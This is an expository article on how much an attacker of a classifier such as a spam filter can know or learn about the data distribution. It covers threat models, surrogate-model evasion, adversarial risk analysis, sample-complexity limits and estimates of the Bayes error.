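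The general definition compares two datasets that differ in one person's record. It requires that no output be more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other, where ε is a number that the designer chooses. If an attacker starts out thinking it equally likely that a record is in the dataset or not, the output can't make them more than e^ε / (1 + e^ε) certain that it is. For ε = 0.1, this is 52.5%. The proof makes no assumption about the population, so granting the attacker the distribution costs nothing. (The guarantee has a different weakness, which Beatson and colleagues point out: it relies on organisations to apply it to the data they hold.)

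For other guarantees, protection against an informed adversary involves a trade-off. In *Robust Learnability of Sample-Compressible Distributions under Noisy or Adversarial Perturbations*, Boushehrian and Najafi (2025) consider a learner trying to estimate an unknown distribution from examples, some of which an adversary has altered. The adversary knows the true distribution, the family it belongs to and all the original examples, and can change a limited number of them by a limited amount. The learner knows only the family, not which examples were altered.

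They prove that the learner can still succeed for families in which a few well-chosen examples suffice to reconstruct a distribution approximately. For a bell curve, two examples are enough, one near each of the points one standard deviation from the mean. Their midpoint approximates the mean, and half the distance between them approximates the standard deviation. The learner doesn't have to know which examples these are, because it can build a candidate distribution from every small subset and use fresh data to choose among the candidates.

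Handling this adversary takes extra data. In their bound, the number of examples needed grows with the square of the number altered, so a training set 100 times as large is guaranteed to tolerate only about 10 times as many altered examples. It isn't clear how much of the extra data is needed because of what the adversary knows, and how much because it can alter examples at all. The theorem is also about estimating distributions, not training classifiers, and it allows the learner unlimited computing time.

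Few defences in use have a proof of either kind. NIST observes that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, and that designers adopt most defences because they appear to work. For a defence without a proof, assuming the attacker knows the distribution makes the test harder but doesn't guarantee security.

### Does Kerckhoffs' principle cover a fact of nature?

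Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a general rule in computer security, a system's security shouldn't depend on secrets that its designer can't realistically expect to keep, because one leak would destroy that security. Cryptographers therefore assume that the attacker knows the encryption method but not the key.

Huang and colleagues apply the principle to learning systems one component at a time. They think designers should assume that attackers know the learning algorithm. Features are harder to keep secret than they seem, because many systems use the same standard ones and an attacker can often approximate the rest. They find it more reasonable to assume that the attacker has limited knowledge of the data, since organisations often protect user data separately.

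The joint distribution doesn't fit this scheme, because the designer doesn't know it. An intruder who copied all of an email provider's files would get the code, the trained filter and the training emails, but not the eight probabilities in the table, because nobody at the provider knows them. Read literally, Kerckhoffs' principle supports assuming a white-box attacker who also has the training set, but not an informed attacker.

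A looser reading gives a better argument. Relying on secrecy is dangerous because designers can't control what other people find out. They have even less control over the distribution than over a key, since a provider can replace a stolen key but not the population of emails. Attackers can also gather their own samples, and a patient one might end up with more than the provider. So a design shouldn't rely on the attacker knowing less about the population than the defender does. This is a good reason to grant attackers an estimate at least as good as the defender's, and perhaps a much better one, though a real attacker can only approach perfect knowledge.

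Cryptographers sometimes grant an attacker perfect knowledge of something the designer doesn't know. In a one-time pad, the sender flips a secret fair coin for each bit of the message and reverses the bit if the coin lands heads. The encrypted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message was. An eavesdropper who knows that 90% of messages are "no" will still be 90% sure of "no" after intercepting one. This holds for any distribution of messages, so the pad is secure even if the eavesdropper knows the true one.

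In both the one-time pad and the clinic's survey, protection comes from randomness that the designer controls. An ordinary spam filter has no such protection. It is weakest where spam and legitimate mail look alike, and the distribution determines where that happens. Huang and colleagues considered whether a secret random choice made during training could serve as a sort of key, but they knew of no strong guarantees from it and pointed out that many different random choices may produce the same classifier. Kerckhoffs' principle is therefore not enough to decide whether to assume that a classifier's attacker knows the distribution. That assumption needs its own justification, such as evidence that attackers can approximate the distribution in practice, unless it is used in a proof that works for any distribution.

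### Samples and surrogates

A researcher can give the attacker a sample from the distribution, so that the attacker is neither ignorant nor all-knowing. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) describes an attacker with limited knowledge, who knows the features and the type of classifier but not the trained model or its training data. This attacker collects other examples from the same distribution as the training data and trains a surrogate classifier on them. The attacker then looks for a change that fools the surrogate while keeping the input within a fixed distance of the original, and tries the changed input on the real classifier. The experimenter chooses the size of the sample, and so can vary and measure how much the attacker knows.

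Biggio and Roli turn this into a general scheme with four components: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker either knows each component or has an estimate of it. In the most common case of limited knowledge, the attacker knows the features and the kind of algorithm, has a dataset from a similar source and estimates the parameters from it. Even attackers with supposedly zero knowledge have some. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels, and anyone attacking a malware detector that watches programs run has to know that it does, or they might waste effort adding code that never runs. The joint distribution isn't one of the four components and comes in only as the ideal source of the attacker's sample.

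A surrogate trained on true labels approximates the best rule for the population, while one trained on the target's own answers approximates the target, including its mistakes. For example, the filter trained on ten emails passes emails with both features, although most of them are spam. A spammer whose surrogate was trained on a large set of correctly labelled emails would wrongly conclude that adding "invoice" to an email with a link is useless against this filter, whereas a spammer who trained the surrogate on the filter's answers would correctly learn that it works.

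In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the attacker trains a small neural network to reproduce a target model's class probabilities, searches for a damaging change to the input in 50 steps, and then submits the altered input to the target. The attacker needs the target's output probabilities but not its parameters. The experiment also tests random changes of the same maximum size, to separate the damage caused by the attack's direction from the damage caused by the disturbance alone.

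People who want realistic attackers could reply that even a sample from the right distribution is generous. A spammer can easily collect spam, but would have a harder time collecting other people's real invoices. Those who prefer a worst case object that a result for one sample size may not hold for a larger one. The researcher has to choose a sample size, and a filter that withstands a spammer with 500 emails might fail against one with 50,000.

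### Probabilities in place of common knowledge

The other way to model partial knowledge is to put probabilities on whatever each side doesn't know about the other. Game theorists usually assume common knowledge, under which the players share information about their gains, costs and probabilities. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Ríos Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) doubt that this assumption holds in security, where adversaries try to conceal information. They hold that attackers, except perhaps insiders, almost never have perfect knowledge of a system, and that partial knowledge is the most common case. But they allow that assuming perfect knowledge can be useful when the defender moves first and the attacker has time to watch the system.

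Their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, advises one side only, normally the defender. It treats the attacker's choice as a random event and works out its probability by modelling the attacker's decision. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, apply this to a classifier that receives a possibly altered message x′. In simplified notation, the classifier should flag x′ when

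Σ P(x, spam) P(x → x′) > c P(x′, legitimate)

Here c is how many times worse a false alarm is than a missed spam. The sum runs over every original message x that a spammer could have turned into x′, and P(x → x′) is the probability the defender assigns to the spammer doing so. With common knowledge, each probability would be 0 or 1, because the defender could work out the attack exactly.

In the earlier spam table with c = 3, let r be the defender's probability that a spammer adds "invoice" to a link-only email. The defender then expects link-only spam to make up 0.24(1 − r) of all mail and spam with both features to make up 0.08 + 0.24r. Flagging either kind of email is worthwhile only if its spam share exceeds 3 × 0.06 = 0.18. The best filter therefore flags emails with only a link if r is below 25%, emails with both features if r is above about 42%, and neither kind if r is in between.

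The defender finds r by simulating the spammer. In each run, the defender draws values for the spammer's gain from delivering spam, the cost of altering it and the spammer's belief about the chance of being caught, then computes the spammer's best move. If adding the word is best in 300 of 1,000 runs, r is 30%.

The spammer's belief about being caught is awkward to model because it depends on what the spammer thinks the filter does, which depends on what the spammer thinks the defender expects, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping when there is no more information to use and assuming a vague distribution there. As a shortcut, they centre the spammer's belief on the defender's own estimate of how likely the message is to be spam.

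Ríos Insua and colleagues tested the method on 4,601 emails described by 54 words, with an attacker who could add at most one word to each spam message. They report that the attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary naive Bayes filter from 89% to 76% and raised the share of spam that got through from 19% to 50%. The filter that modelled the attacker stayed above 90% accuracy and was more accurate than naive Bayes even on unaltered mail.

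That comparison favours the method, because the defender's beliefs about the attacker's gains and costs were centred on the correct values. In a second, harder test, Naveiro and colleagues moved the attacker's belief about being caught away from the value the defender expected, and compared their filter with a game-theoretic one that treated the expected value as certain. Their filter did better when the attacker's belief was far from that value, and its accuracy was at least 87% throughout. It did worse when the attacker behaved almost exactly as expected and the defender had allowed for a lot of uncertainty.

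The original method needs a classifier that models how features are distributed within each class. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks A Bayesian Approach* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) extends it to other classifiers and to more than two classes. The defender generates plausible original inputs, simulates attacks on them and keeps those whose attacked versions match or come close to the input received. In one example, the accuracy of a malware classifier with 76 yes/no features fell without this protection from 69% to 53% when an attacker could alter one feature, and to 42% when the attacker could alter four.

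Neither version assumes that anyone knows the joint distribution. The defender estimates it from training data and assumes that nobody has tampered with those data. Adversarial risk analysis drops the assumption that the players know each other's aims and beliefs, which is separate from the assumption that they know the population. It also gives up the main attraction of a worst-case analysis, because the filter is best on average over the attackers the defender imagined, and a spammer who does something the defender thought very unlikely can still get through.

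### What attackers can reach in practice

NIST's 2025 taxonomy sorts attacks on predictive systems by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its three classes of knowledge, white-box, grey-box and black-box, concern the machine-learning system, not the population it serves. The distribution appears among the attacker's goals, in property inference, where an attacker tries to learn properties of the distribution of the training data. An attacker who already knew the population distribution would have much less reason to attempt this.

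To find out how often attackers have each kind of access, which a taxonomy can't show, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Their anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, including whether outsiders could reach a system's training data, the inputs it receives in use, and the model. They then compared the answers with what six well-studied types of attack require, including evasion, poisoning and membership inference.

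All six were possible in some settings, but researchers often assumed attackers could do more than they can in practice. Outsiders could generally either query a model and see its outputs or not reach it at all. Work on poisoning assumed that attackers could alter unrealistically large shares of the training data, and work on black-box evasion assumed unrealistically many queries. The assumptions behind privacy attacks also didn't match how companies use AI.

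These findings support assuming more modest attackers, but they also count against some modest attacker models, since training a surrogate on a target's answers may take more queries than the target's owner allows. The survey measured only access that companies knew about, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that it is a first look at publicly exposed weaknesses and that real systems may be more exposed. They recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities, so the sample may not represent the industry. The questions were also about access to data and models, so they don't show how much an attacker could learn about the population by other means. For some attacks, a rough idea of the population is enough. Someone attacking an image classifier, for example, may need only images similar to those in the training set.

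The assumption may be less unrealistic in industry, where datasets often have fewer features than those in research. Fewer features mean fewer probabilities to estimate, so an attacker with a decent sample could get closer to the true distribution of a small commercial dataset than to that of a large collection of photographs.

### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement depends on four questions of fact. The first is how much an attacker can learn about the distribution from a finite training set. If a modest sample were enough, an attacker who knows the distribution would be a fair approximation of one who works to estimate it from data, and the objection that the assumption is unrealistic would be much weaker.

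General limits on learning account for distributions that are very hard to learn, and real data may be easier. So it also matters how close, in practice, estimates come to the true posterior and classifiers come to the Bayes error.

How much this assumption matters depends on what knowing the distribution would add to an attack. A spammer who knows the filter's exact rule can already evade it. If the true probabilities would hardly improve on white-box access or a good surrogate, granting them makes an analysis only slightly more pessimistic, but if they would help a lot, the choice of threat model could decide whether a defence looks safe.

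If everyone knew the distribution, the defender could deploy the Bayes-optimal classifier. That classifier is optimal for unaltered inputs, but this does not guarantee that it would withstand an attacker who can alter them.

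## What a finite training set can reveal

A provider who wants the Bayes-optimal filter and an attacker who wants to predict it both have to work from examples. Suppose someone collects 50 emails from the population in the spam table. About seven will have both a link and the word "invoice". In the population, 57% of such emails are spam, but in about 35% of samples of seven, most are legitimate. Reducing that chance to 5% requires about 130 emails with both features, or more than 900 emails in total.

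The other three feature vectors have more lopsided labels, so the chance of a wrong majority is about 1% or less for each. A wrong decision about emails with both features adds only 2 percentage points of error, so a filter learned from 50 emails has an expected true error of about 21%, compared with a Bayes error of 20%.

The same 50 emails give much poorer estimates of the eight probabilities. Spam with both features makes up 8% of all mail, so a sample of 50 contains four such emails on average. Samples with two or six are common, and they give estimates of 4% and 12%.

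### Counting cells

Each combination of a feature vector and a label is a cell in the probability table. The error in an estimated table is usually measured by its total variation distance from the true one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two tables give to the same set of cells. This distance equals half the sum of the absolute differences between matching entries. *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* uses this measure because it limits the error in the average of any quantity between 0 and 1. For example, someone whose table is within 0.05 of the truth can calculate any filter's error rate to within 5 percentage points.

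The table below gives approximate figures for a learner who uses the frequencies in a sample as estimates of the eight probabilities.

| Emails in sample | Chance of mislabelling emails with both features | Expected excess error | Expected total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 12% | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 5,000 | 0.01% | almost 0 | 0.014 |

The distance between the estimated and true distributions shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so each extra decimal place of precision takes 100 times as much data. The excess error vanishes much sooner, because the filter is optimal once the majority label in the sample matches the true majority label for every combination of features.

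The number of cells matters even more. Canonne (2020), in *A short note on learning discrete distributions*, gives two short proofs that on the order of k/e² examples are enough to learn a distribution over k cells to within distance e. One of them looks at sets of cells. If the estimate is off by more than e, then some set of cells has a share of the sample that exceeds its true probability by more than e. For any one set, the chance of this is at most exp(−2ne²) with n examples. There are 2ᵏ sets, so the chance that it happens to any of them is at most 2ᵏ exp(−2ne²). That is below δ once

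n ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2e²

For the eight cells of the spam table, about 1,700 emails are enough to be 95% sure of a distance of at most 0.05.

No method can do much better in general. If the k cells are divided into pairs, with one cell in each pair slightly more likely than the other, finding the likelier cell in a pair is like finding which way a coin is slightly biased, which takes on the order of 1/e² tosses. Each example falls into only one of the k/2 pairs, so getting most pairs right takes on the order of k/e² examples.

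Twenty yes/no features have about a million possible vectors and therefore about two million cells, so the formula requires about 290 million emails. With 100 features, there are about 10³⁰ vectors, and the formula requires more than 10³² emails. If a feature can take infinitely many values, no number of examples is enough for every distribution, as *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) notes.

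Checking a guess about a distribution takes fewer examples than learning the distribution from nothing. *$\ell_p$ Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (2014) covers the problem of deciding whether a distribution over k cells is uniform or at least e away from uniform, which takes on the order of √k/e² examples. For two million cells, √k is only about 1,400. But an attacker can benefit from this only if they already have a full candidate table to check.

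Assumptions about structure can reduce the data needed far more. *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (2022) considers independent features. If the 100 features were independent within each class, as naive Bayes assumes, 201 numbers would determine the whole distribution: 100 frequencies for spam, 100 for legitimate mail and the share of spam. A few thousand emails of each class would be enough to estimate each frequency to within a percentage point or two. But if the features aren't independent within each class, the estimate converges to the wrong distribution, however many emails the learner collects.

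### Many distributions fit the same sample

Suppose a learner has 10,000 emails described by 20 yes/no features. The emails cover at most 10,000 of the roughly one million possible feature vectors. The sample would look the same whether emails with the remaining vectors were all spam or all legitimate.

How much this matters depends on how often new emails have vectors that are missing from the sample. Statisticians call the total probability of these unseen vectors the missing mass. The share of examples whose vector occurs only once in the sample is a good estimate of it. If a few thousand vectors account for nearly all mail, the missing mass is small and the learner can ignore most of the million. If the mail is spread evenly over all the vectors, nearly every new email has a vector that the learner has never seen.

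Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, showed that no learning rule performs well on every distribution with a finite sample. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, state that for any learning rule and sample size, there are distributions with a Bayes error of zero on which the rule's expected error is arbitrarily close to one half.

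The proof imagines K equally common feature vectors and picks a label for each by tossing a fair coin once. After that the labels never change, so the Bayes error is zero. A new email has a vector that is missing from the sample with probability (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. For such an email, the sample contains no information about the result of the coin toss, so any rule is wrong half the time. Averaged over all the ways the coins could have landed, the expected error is therefore at least

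½ (1 − 1/K)ⁿ

An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so at least one labelling of the vectors gives the rule an error at least this high. With 20 features and 10,000 emails, the bound is 49.5%. Larger samples don't guarantee a low error, because K can be larger too. Devroye and colleagues remark that even 100 million examples don't guarantee an error within 25 percentage points of the Bayes error.

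In this theorem the bad distribution depends on the sample size. Devroye and colleagues prove that even on a fixed distribution, no learning rule's excess error is guaranteed to fall at a particular speed, such as c/n, where c depends on the distribution. For any learning rule and any sequence of numbers that starts at 1/16 or below and falls steadily towards zero, however slowly, there is a single distribution with zero Bayes error on which the rule's expected error never drops below the sequence. For example, the sequence could still be at 1/32 after a billion examples and at 1/48 after 10⁹⁹.

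The construction again uses coin tosses, but now with infinitely many feature vectors, whose probabilities fall very slowly from the common ones to the rare ones. After any number of examples, the unseen vectors together still have several times the probability needed to keep the error above the chosen sequence. The rule mislabels about half of them, weighted by probability. Thomas Cover proved a weaker version in 1968, for sequences that shrink like a small power of 1/n, and Devroye's 1982 paper extended it to sequences that shrink at any speed. In both of those results, the error exceeds the sequence infinitely often, but not necessarily at every sample size.

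Devroye and Lugosi (1995) distinguish bounds whose bad distribution changes with the sample size from those that use one distribution throughout. The difference matters because, as Antos and Lugosi explain, a bound of the first kind gives the worst error at each sample size, but the error on each distribution could still fall exponentially fast. In the spam table, for example, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, because none of the four feature vectors is exactly half spam.

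David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem extends the coin-toss argument to learning rules. Averaged over all possible labellings, every rule is equally accurate on inputs outside the training set. Suppose two feature vectors are missing from the sample, so there are four ways to label them. Any rule gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither right under the last, for an average accuracy of one half. A rule that does better than another on some labellings must therefore do worse on others.

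Some spam filters are still better than others. The average gives the same weight to every labelling, and almost all labellings are patternless, like a list of coin tosses. We don't expect real spam to look like that, since emails that differ in one minor feature usually have the same label. The theorem does rule out a guarantee that requires no assumptions about the distribution. Without relying on averages, Devroye and colleagues make the related point that for every learning rule, there is another rule and a distribution on which the other rule has a lower expected error at every sample size.

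### Estimating the Bayes error

A defender can easily measure the error of a given filter. If its true error is 22%, a test on 10,000 fresh labelled emails will usually come within 1 percentage point of that. Finding out how much of the 22% is unavoidable is much harder.

Devroye and colleagues prove that, for any sample size and any method of estimating the Bayes error, there is a distribution for which the estimate is off by almost 25 percentage points on average. Their proof compares two situations. In one, the label of every email is a fresh coin toss, so the Bayes error is 50%. In the other, one coin toss per feature vector fixes its label permanently, so the Bayes error is zero. Telling these apart requires seeing the same vector at least twice and checking whether the labels agree. If no vector repeats, the samples look exactly alike. An estimate of 25% is then wrong by 25 points in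 both situations, and any other estimate does at least as badly on average over the two.

A sample can contain repeated vectors even when it is much smaller than the number of possible vectors, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. With a million equally common vectors, a sample of 1,000 emails has about a 39% chance of containing a repeat. With 10³⁰ vectors, a sample of any realistic size almost certainly contains none.

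Given ever more data, one can estimate the Bayes error by training a rule whose error approaches it and measuring that rule's error on fresh data. But Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, proved that no estimate has a guaranteed rate of convergence without further conditions on the distribution. Similarly, Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003), in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, report that no estimate of the smallest possible squared error in predicting a number can converge rapidly for all distributions. They then study estimators for the case where the best prediction can't change abruptly between nearby inputs.

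Without assumptions about the population, therefore, neither a defender nor an attacker can be sure from a sample alone how close a filter is to optimal.

### Rules that work for every distribution

In 1977, Stone's *Consistent Nonparametric Regression* gave the first proof that some learning rules approach the Bayes error for every distribution as the training set grows. Such rules are called universally consistent. A simple one labels a new input by majority vote among the k training examples closest to it. For this rule to be universally consistent, k must grow without limit as the sample size n grows, but become a vanishing fraction of n. Setting k to the square root of n meets both conditions, so k is 100 for 10,000 examples and 1,000 for a million.

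The two conditions deal with different sources of error. The voters' labels are partly random, but this randomness averages out as the number of voters grows. The voters also differ from the new input, so their posteriors may differ from its posterior. When k is a small fraction of n, the voters are close enough to the input for this difference to disappear.

A vote among a fixed number of neighbours isn't enough to reach the Bayes error. Cover and Peter Hart proved in the 1960s that if a filter copies the label of the single nearest example, its error approaches a limit of at most twice the Bayes error as the training set grows. On the spam table, this filter copies the label of one earlier email with the same features. It is wrong whenever the two labels differ, which happens 30% of the time, compared with a Bayes error of 20%.

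Adding data can temporarily make the single-neighbour rule worse. In an example from Devroye and colleagues, one class is always at 0 and the other is spread evenly from −1,000 to 1,000. If the first class makes up 10% of the inputs, the expected error is 18% with one training example and about 19% with two.

Stone's theorem is compatible with the theorem about finite samples. For each distribution, a universally consistent rule gets within 1 percentage point of the Bayes error at some sample size, but no single size is enough for every distribution. Someone who doesn't know the distribution therefore can't calculate how many examples they need, and even a million may be far too few.

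A learner can get a guarantee at a known sample size if it aims for a weaker goal than the Bayes error. Suppose it considers only linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature present and flag an email if the total passes a threshold. The learner chooses the filter that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. A bound that goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis limits how much higher this filter's error rate can be than that of the best linear filter, whatever the distribution. For 100 features, the version in Devroye and colleagues' book guarantees a gap of at most 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, from about 95 million emails. The bound is loose, but 95 million is still far fewer than the 10³² emails needed to learn the full table.

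However, the best linear filter may be far from optimal. In the earlier example where every spam email has exactly one of two features and every legitimate email has both or neither, the best linear filter misclassifies 25% of emails, although the Bayes error is zero.

### From posteriors to decisions

Many classifiers first estimate the posterior and then flag an input if the estimate is above one half. Statisticians call this a plug-in rule, because it puts the estimate where the Bayes-optimal classifier has the true posterior. Write η(x) for the true posterior of spam, as before, and η̂(x) for the estimate. Then

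excess error ≤ 2 E|η(x) − η̂(x)|

where E is the average over new inputs. In words, the excess error is at most twice the average error in the estimated posterior.

Choosing a different label from the Bayes classifier at x raises the probability of error there by |2η(x) − 1|, which is twice the distance from η(x) to one half. The plug-in rule does this only if η̂(x) and η(x) are on opposite sides of one half, in which case the distance between them is at least the distance from η(x) to one half. The increase at x is therefore at most 2|η(x) − η̂(x)|, and averaging over x proves the bound.

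An accurate estimate of the posterior is therefore enough for a good classifier, and the learner doesn't have to estimate P(x), the distribution of the inputs. A classifier can also be good when its posterior estimates are inaccurate. On the spam table, the naive Bayes posteriors are off by 5.7 percentage points on average, so the bound allows an excess error of up to 11.4 points, but naive Bayes still reaches the Bayes error.

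Devroye and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the classes never overlap and the true posterior is always 0 or 1. An estimate of 0.49 for every legitimate email and 0.51 for every spam email is wrong by 0.49 everywhere, but it classifies every email correctly. They also prove that, in general, as the posterior estimates approach the truth, the excess error falls faster than the root mean squared error of the estimates. When the Bayes error is zero, the excess error is at most four times the mean squared error. With a root mean squared error of 0.05, the classifier is then wrong at most 1% of the time, whereas the general bound would allow 10%.

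This advantage holds only for a known threshold. An attacker who doesn't know how the defender weighs false positives against false negatives would need to estimate the posterior fairly accurately over a wide range of thresholds, which takes more data than copying one decision rule.

### Smoothness, margins and the cost of dimension

We can say how quickly a classifier approaches the Bayes error only if we assume something about the distribution. A common assumption is that the posterior is smooth, meaning that similar inputs have similar probabilities of being spam.

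Suppose each input consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the posterior differs between two inputs by at most the distance between them. A learner can divide the space into small cubes with sides of length h and estimate the posterior in each cube by the share of spam among the examples in it. There are two sources of error:

- Inputs in the same cube can have different posteriors. This error is on the order of h.
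- Each cube contains only about nhᵈ examples if the inputs are evenly spread, so the share of spam in it varies by chance. This error is on the order of 1/√(nhᵈ).

Smaller cubes reduce the first error but increase the second. The best compromise makes them about equal, which happens when h is n^(−1/(d+2)). The error in the posterior is then of the same order, so halving it takes 2^(d+2) times as many examples.

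| Number of features | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times as much |
| 2 | 16 times as much |
| 10 | 4,096 times as much |
| 20 | 4.2 million times as much |
| 100 | 5 × 10³⁰ times as much |

This growth is called the curse of dimensionality. It occurs because most small cubes in a space with many dimensions contain no examples, so a learner has few close neighbours to average over.

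A cleverer estimator wouldn't help under the same assumption. Charles Stone derived the best possible rates for smooth functions in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators* (1980) and a 1982 paper. If the posterior has β bounded derivatives, the error can fall at the rate n^(−β/(2β+d)) and no faster. Greater smoothness can make up for many features. With 20 features, halving the error takes 4.2 million times as much data if the posterior has one bounded derivative, but 16 times as much if it has 10.

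A second kind of assumption limits how many inputs have a posterior close to one half, so that small errors in the estimated posterior rarely change the predicted label. The usual form, the margin assumption, is that the probability of drawing an input whose posterior is within t of one half, but not equal to it, is at most a constant times t^α. The assumption imposes no restriction when α is 0, and larger values of α allow fewer borderline inputs.

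Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, combined the two assumptions. If the inputs are also spread fairly evenly over their range, the excess error of a suitable plug-in rule falls at the rate n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)). With two features and β = 1, halving the excess error takes 16 times as much data if α is 0, and 4 times as much if α is 1. They also constructed plug-in rules whose excess error falls faster than 1/n. This refuted earlier conjectures that no rule could converge that fast and that plug-in rules were generally slower than rules chosen to make the fewest training mistakes. They also proved that their rates can't be improved.

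These results are useful only if their assumptions are true, and a sample can't establish that. Devroye and colleagues point out that we can't tell from data whether the posterior is twice differentiable. A guaranteed rate also requires a known limit on how fast the posterior changes. Even knowing that it was infinitely differentiable wouldn't provide that limit, because a smooth function can still rise and fall millions of times between two neighbouring examples.

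Still, smoothness and margins seem more plausible for real mail than labels chosen by coin tosses. If they hold even roughly, an attacker with a moderate sample can build a classifier close to the best one while knowing very little about most of the eight, two million or 10³⁰ probabilities in the table. This weakens the objection that an attacker can't know the distribution, at least for attacks that need only the Bayes-optimal decisions. The objection still applies to attackers who need the probabilities themselves, such as the players in Dalvi and colleagues' game, where a small error in one entry halved the spammers' best mixture.

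### What more data can't fix

All of these theorems assume that the examples are independent draws from the population on which the classifier will be used. Devroye and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption indeed". If the assumption fails, a larger sample may only make the learner more confident in a wrong answer.

Suppose a provider labels an email as spam if a user presses the "report spam" button and as legitimate otherwise. Users report 80% of spam and never report legitimate mail. Spam with both features makes up 8% of all mail, and legitimate mail with both features makes up 6%, but in the labeled data these figures become 6.4% and 7.6%. With enough data, the learner is certain to infer, wrongly, that most emails with both features are legitimate. The same error occurs whenever users leave more than one in eight spam emails unreported.

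Random labelling mistakes do less harm if they are equally likely for both classes. If each label had a 20% chance of being wrong regardless of the true class, the posterior of every feature vector would move towards one half without crossing it. The learner would need more examples but would still learn the optimal filter.

Biased data collection can distort the measurement of a classifier as well as its training. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examined detectors of malicious Android apps, for which researchers had published F1 scores of up to 0.99. The F1 score combines the share of flagged apps that are malicious with the share of malicious apps that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The paper argues that two kinds of bias commonly inflate these scores. One is spatial bias, where the mix of apps in the training or test data differs from the mix the detector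 would meet in use.

This effect can be large. A detector that catches 95% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 score of 0.95 if half the test apps are malicious. If only 10% are malicious, about a third of the apps the same detector flags are harmless, and its F1 score falls to 0.79.

The other is temporal bias, where the training set includes apps newer than some in the test set. The detector then learns from malware that didn't yet exist when those test apps appeared, which no deployed detector could do. Splitting several years of data at random causes this mistake. To avoid it, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed rules for how to divide the data by time and how to mix the classes. They applied these rules to three published detectors and 129,000 apps spanning more than three years.

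The distribution changes over time. Suppose the share of spam among emails with both features rises steadily from 30% to 57% over a year. A learner who pools the whole year's mail finds an average of about 44% and lets these emails through, although by the end of the year most of them are spam. Collecting ten times as many emails from the same year wouldn't help. Using only the latest month gives a more current estimate, but with more random error, because it uses only a twelfth of the data.

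The extended version of the work, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that malware classifiers may not perform consistently over time even when they are retrained on new data. It also lets researchers measure performance over a chosen period, such as the next three months, which is more informative than a single score when a detector's accuracy is declining. Change over time limits attackers too, because a spammer who obtained the exact probabilities in January would have an outdated table by June and would have to keep estimating the probabilities like everyone else.

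Some changes in the distribution happen because of the classifier. If every spammer who sends a link without "invoice" starts adding the word, the error of the filter trained on ten emails rises from 22% to 46%, which is worse than flagging nothing. A billion emails sampled before the change would show the old table almost perfectly, but not the new one. Retraining on the new mail would help only until spammers responded to the new filter, as in Dalvi and colleagues' game.

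## How close estimates and learned models come

The theorems about finite samples concern the worst possible distributions, and real photographs and emails may be easier to learn from. Researchers also have datasets in which dozens of people label each input, and generative models that learn to imitate the data, neither of which those theorems take into account. On some image benchmarks, trained classifiers now come within a few tenths of a percentage point of the estimated Bayes error. Estimates of the probabilities themselves are much less certain, because they depend on who labelled the data or on which model stands in for the distribution.

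### The Bayes error from soft labels

No estimate of the Bayes error from ordinary labelled examples is reliable for every distribution, and methods that work well with one feature can fail with many. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, estimate the posterior at each example by averaging the labels of similar examples. With one feature, they estimated a Bayes error of 0.1426, and the true value was 0.1427. But their error bound weakens rapidly as the number of features grows (the curse of dimensionality), and even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 features.

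Soft labels avoid this problem. A soft label is a probability instead of a single class, and in practice it is usually the share of annotators who chose the class. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate the two-class Bayes error as

(1/n) Σ min(cᵢ, 1 − cᵢ)

where cᵢ is the soft label of input i. If five emails have soft labels of 0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, the minimums are 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and the estimate is 12%.

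The formula doesn't use the inputs, so the number of features doesn't matter. If the soft labels are the exact posteriors, 10,000 of them are enough to estimate the true error to within 0.7 percentage points with 95% confidence. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because a single exact soft label shows whether an input's label is random or fixed, while ordinary labels may not. The remaining difficulty is obtaining the soft labels.

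The estimate is also only one number. Ishida and colleagues point out that when the less likely label has a probability of 0.1, the posterior probability of the positive class could be either 0.1 or 0.9. An attacker who knew that the Bayes error for spam filtering was 20% would still not know which emails the best filter flags.

When soft labels are shares of a few votes, the error estimate is too low on average. In the spam table, 57% of emails with both features are spam, so these emails should contribute an error of 43%. Suppose each email gets three independent labels, and its estimated error is the share of the less common label. That share is zero if all three agree and one third if they split two to one, so the average is only 24%. With 50 labels per email, the average is about 42%, and with one label, the estimate is always zero.

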